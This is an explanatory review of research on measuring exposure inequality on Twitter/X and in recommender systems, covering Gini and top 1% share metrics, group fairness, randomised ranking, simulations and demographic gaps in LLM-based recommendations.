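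An index of 0.45 does not mean that X had become more equal since 2021, because Ye and colleagues counted only authors who appeared in a given account's timeline, whereas Twitter's researchers included millions with no impressions. Ye and colleagues also gave tweets near the top of the timeline much more weight, assuming that the first 20% receive 70% of readers' attention. That weighting creates some inequality by itself. They could use their balanced accounts as a baseline for political bias, but they had no similar baseline for how much inequality the algorithm had added.

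Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, argue that algorithms are not the root cause of inequality in online interactions. They analysed posts and reactions on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, in five-day windows. To keep a few huge accounts from dominating the results, they calculated the Gini index from the logarithm of each user's typical number of posts or reactions. The index was often close to 1 and changed little over time. They conclude that inequality is a structural result of limited attention and of the way platforms make content visible, and that superficial changes do little to reduce it.

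The data from Pecile and colleagues do not rule out the algorithm as a cause. They measured reactions instead of views, and never compared different feeds on the same platform. All their X data date from 2019 or later, after Twitter had introduced ranking, so inequality could have been stable because a ranking algorithm kept it high throughout. Inequality was also similar across topics on the same platform, which they themselves suggest may reflect features such as recommendation systems. Taking logarithms shrinks the largest values but leaves zeros as zeros, so an index near 1 may mostly mean that the typical post gets no reaction.

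Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, did vary the feed, but on a simulated platform. A large language model generated the posts, reposts and follows of 500 fictional users. The platform filled each timeline with five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers, favouring strangers' posts that already had many reposts. When Larooij and Törnberg showed the strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the Gini index fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203.

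This suggests that ranking by popularity can greatly increase inequality. Considerable inequality remained without it, though some of that was due to chance. Posts received only 1.1 reposts on average, so even if every post had an equal chance of being reposted, the Gini index would be about 0.5. The experiment also differs from a return to Twitter's old chronological feed, because half of every simulated timeline still came from strangers, which let new posts reach people who had never heard of their authors.

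## Whether less inequality means more fairness, and what became of the method

An inequality metric doesn't depend on who is at the top or the bottom, so it can improve while a disadvantaged group gains nothing. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues concede this in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) and illustrate it with six people in two groups of three. The values below reproduce their reported results. The group gap is the average distance between each group's mean and the mean of the two group means.

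| | Group A | Group B | Group means | Group gap | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 50 | 20 and 46.7 | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| First and last person swap | 50, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 10 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Transfers within groups | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 50, 45 | 20 and 46.7 | 13.3 | 0.21 |

The swap removes the group gap but leaves the Gini index unchanged, because it only rearranges the same six values. In the last row, the third person gives ten units to the first, and the sixth gives five to the fourth. The Gini index falls, yet group A still has less than half as much as group B. A platform therefore cannot tell from arithmetic alone whether lower inequality will narrow its group gaps.

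### A test on accounts linked to voter records

To test whether lower inequality goes with more fairness in practice, Ghosh and colleagues needed demographic data that Twitter lacked. They used a panel of 1.6 million accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records. They kept the authors who had tweeted at least once in every month of 2021, about 174,600 people with 269 million tweets. For each day, they added up each author's likes and retweets and calculated the Gini index and the top 1% share. They also calculated the average for each gender, race, age group and party affiliation.

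They summarised the differences between groups with two measures. The first was the average gap used in the table. The second was 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest, which in the six-person example is 0.57 at the start and 0 after the swap. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the most unequal days also had the largest group differences. This correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

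For the average gap, the correlations reached 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs, such as race and gender. They were weaker for the worst-off comparison, though still mostly positive. The correlation for party affiliation was low and not statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that companies could use inequality metrics as a proxy for average group gaps they cannot measure directly.

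They also find the party result reassuring because it suggests to them that tuning Twitter with these metrics would not much affect the balance between political groups. That is a lot to infer from the lack of a significant correlation. When they combined party with gender or race, the low correlation largely disappeared.

The high correlations for the average gap are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghosh and colleagues measured that gap in raw likes and retweets. If every author's total doubled, the gap would double too, even though each group's share of the total would stay the same. A few very popular tweets can also raise both the gap and the inequality metrics. Suppose two groups of 1,000 authors both average 10 likes, then one author's tweet gets 50,000. That author's group now averages about 60, so the gap rises from 0 to 25. The Gini index and the top 1% share also rise sharply,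 whichever group the author belongs to.

The worst-off comparison is a ratio, so a general rise in activity does not affect it, and its correlations were indeed lower. But a single viral tweet can still push it up by raising the highest group mean. Repeating the analysis with the authors assigned to groups at random could test for this. If random groups produced similar correlations, the original ones would be weak evidence about gender, race or age.

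The correlations also come from differences between days, which depend on the news as well as on Twitter's ranking. An engineer needs to know what happens to group gaps when a new model reduces inequality, and these correlations don't establish that. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational and that only experiments such as A/B tests could settle the question. Their title's claim that reducing inequality "can improve" group fairness is therefore still a hypothesis.

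The paper's abstract refers to inequality in impressions, but the data contain only likes and retweets because impressions were not public for these accounts. The researchers see some advantage in this, since a like depends on the reader's reaction and a platform therefore cannot reduce inequality in likes just by showing people more tweets they don't want. However, likes reflect readers' choices as well as the platform's, so a group could get its full share of impressions and still receive few likes. The sample is also limited to Americans on the voter rolls, underrepresents Asian users, and leaves out people who tweet only occasionally.

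### When a random order increases inequality

Twitter's researchers had already found another use for the top 1% share, one that requires no demographic data. Four of the inequality paper's authors helped write a follow-up in September 2022, *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), which challenged the common assumption that exposure is most equal when a system shows its candidates in random order.

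Their example has ten readers and ten producers, A to J. The system picks four candidates for each reader and ranks them by relevance, and each reader looks only at the first. Reader 1's candidates are A, B, C and J, reader 2's are B, C, D and J, and so on. Every producer comes first for exactly one reader, so ranking by relevance gives each producer one view. But J is a candidate for all ten readers, usually in last place. If the system shuffles the candidates, J has a one-in-four chance of coming first for each reader and gets 2.5 views on average.

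| Producer | Readers with this candidate | Views when ranked by relevance | Expected views in random order | Expected views when weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each | about 1.1 each |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each | 0.91 to 0.99 each |
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |

Shuffling raises the top 10% share from 10% to 25%. Each reader's list is fair by itself, since all four candidates have equal chances. The inequality comes from the earlier step that chose the candidates. Bower and colleagues explain that something similar can happen on real platforms, which may fill short candidate lists with popular accounts that are not especially relevant to the reader.

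The last column of the table applies the remedy they propose. A standard way to randomise a ranking is to fill each position by a lottery among the remaining candidates, in which more relevant items have better odds. Bower and colleagues changed the weights in that lottery to

weight = α × exp(β × relevance) + 1 / (W + α)

where W is the number of candidate lists that include the item. With large values of α and β, relevance decides almost everything. As α approaches zero, the weight approaches 1/W, so items that are rarely candidates get better odds when they are. In the example, J's weight is then 1/10, compared with 1/3 for a producer with three chances, and J ends up with about as many views as everyone else.

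They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 readers and 1,000 items. Each reader had 40 candidate items and saw 10. A fully random order gave the top 1% of items more than 20% of views. The standard lottery, at its best setting, reduced that to 6%, and the new weights reduced it to 2%. Under perfect equality, the top 1% would get 1% of views, but this is generally impossible because some items are candidates for too few readers.

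The researchers built the problem into this simulation by giving ten items low relevance and a much higher chance of becoming candidates. Those ten items made up exactly 1% of the total, so the top 1% share was well suited to detecting them. A second test used real records of loan applicants, often reused in ranking experiments, but again with artificially unbalanced candidate lists. In that test, the new weights brought the top 1% share below 3%, while the other methods left it at 12% or more. Neither test shows how large the effect was on Twitter, although the researchers write that they had found "in practice" that randomisation could increase inequality.

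### What happened at Twitter

In June 2022, Lazovich and colleagues were exploring how to use the metrics at Twitter so that the people in charge of a product could see what its models did. Lazovich suggested adding them to automated tests and to reviews of new features. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company in late October, and the layoffs that Gizmodo reported in November ended the team's work there.

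The published papers do not document routine use of the metrics inside Twitter. The remark by Bower and colleagues suggests someone had measured exposure inequality on a working system, but they give no figures. By 2024, Ghosh and colleagues were writing about what decision-makers at Twitter "could" do with such metrics. Lazovich did that work at Northeastern University, with data from an academic panel.

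Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023. Readers can learn from the code how the software scores a post, but not how many impressions each author received, so it cannot replace the 2022 figures. The later studies of X described here also lacked company data on exposure.

### Later use and criticism

Lazovich and Lum co-wrote both papers that used the top 1% share, so neither is evidence of independent adoption. The Gini index is much more common in research on recommender systems, but its use there comes from other work. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) presents it as an established way to measure how evenly a system exposes its items. Researchers at a news site applied it to logged impressions and clicks in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), but they compared sections of the site instead of authors.

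Two outside papers cite the 2022 work only in passing, but their criticisms of the Gini index are relevant to it. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, points out that the index can improve when people lose and nobody gains. If four people's scores fall from 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, everyone is worse off, but the index drops slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17. On Twitter, a change that cut everyone's impressions, and popular authors' impressions most of all, could also improve the index.

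Diaz's paper is about how well search engines and recommenders serve their users. Its alternative is to compare the worst-off person under each system, then the next worst-off if those two are tied, and so on. Applied to authors on Twitter, many of whom get no impressions, this rule would favour whichever feed left fewer people with none, regardless of how it treated everyone else. It would usefully supplement the top 1% share, which can miss changes in the number of people with no impressions.

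Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, tested Gini as a measure of how fairly a system treats its users. They started with relevant recommendations for everyone, then gave useless ones to another 10% of users at each step. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users had useless lists, but the Gini index kept rising past that point because zeros push it up. This objection to Gini is weaker for exposure, since a platform where 90% of authors go unseen is plausibly more unequal than one where half do.

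A simulation from July 2026 comes closer to the question that Twitter's team left open, which was how to separate the algorithm's influence from the network's. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, do not cite the 2022 paper, but they calculated the Gini index of creators' visibility under seven feeds. Each run had 1,000 simulated users over 60 days. In one network a few users had very many connections, as on real platforms, and in the other everyone had a similar number. Four of the feeds show the main pattern:

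| Feed | Gini, network with hubs | Gini, network without hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's posts, newest first | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Everyone's posts, most reactions first | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 60% from followed accounts, newest first | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 60% from followed accounts, most reactions first | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Ranking by reactions increased inequality in every case. The network mattered only for feeds that favoured followed accounts, and mattered most when those feeds also ranked by reactions. The simulated users chose at random which posts to react to and never followed anyone new, so the exact values should not carry over to X.

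In the network with hubs, the two feeds that ranked by reactions had almost the same Gini index, but different creators got the most attention. They were creators whose posts happened to get early reactions when posts came from everyone, and creators who already had the most connections when most posts came from followed accounts. The six-person example showed the same problem, and here the two groups are well-connected and poorly connected users.

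One answer is to report several results side by side, as Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) did when they compared two film recommenders in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*. Lorenz curves and Gini indices showed that the newer recommender spread exposure more evenly among films. The newer recommender also closed most of a gap in recommendation quality between men and women. The exposure figures alone could not have shown this second improvement, because they described only films.

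### Group gaps when language models choose the posts

X has begun to build the language model Grok into its recommendation system. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, studied how such a change could affect different groups of authors. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not Grok. Each model repeatedly picked 10 posts from sets of 100, drawn from a pool of 10,000 Twitter posts. The pool came from 1,000 people who had stated their age, race, politics and other characteristics in a survey.

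Even when the models were given only the text, their choices favoured some groups. The share of posts by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The share was 2.7 points lower for people aged 25 to 34 and 4.9 points lower for political centrists. For Black authors, it was lower with all three models, by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

Much of this seems to come from what people write about. The models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% by the youngest. After Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical group difference shrank by about a third, but most of the differences remained statistically significant.

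Adding likes, retweets and follower counts to the models' inputs generally widened the group differences. Adding the authors' demographics as well made little difference. So a company could withhold all demographic information from its recommender and still end up with group gaps, which it would need that same information to find.

The sample was older and more centrist than Twitter's users overall, and the models chose from fixed pools with no information about the reader. Pagan and colleagues also did not calculate how concentrated the recommendations were among authors, so their results do not show whether an inequality metric would have detected the gaps.

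Their experiment applied 90 combinations of model, instructions and available information to the same posts. An analyst could calculate the top 1% share for each combination and compare it with the group gaps. Unlike the daily data that Ghosh and colleagues used, this comparison would show whether the two change together when only the recommender changes.
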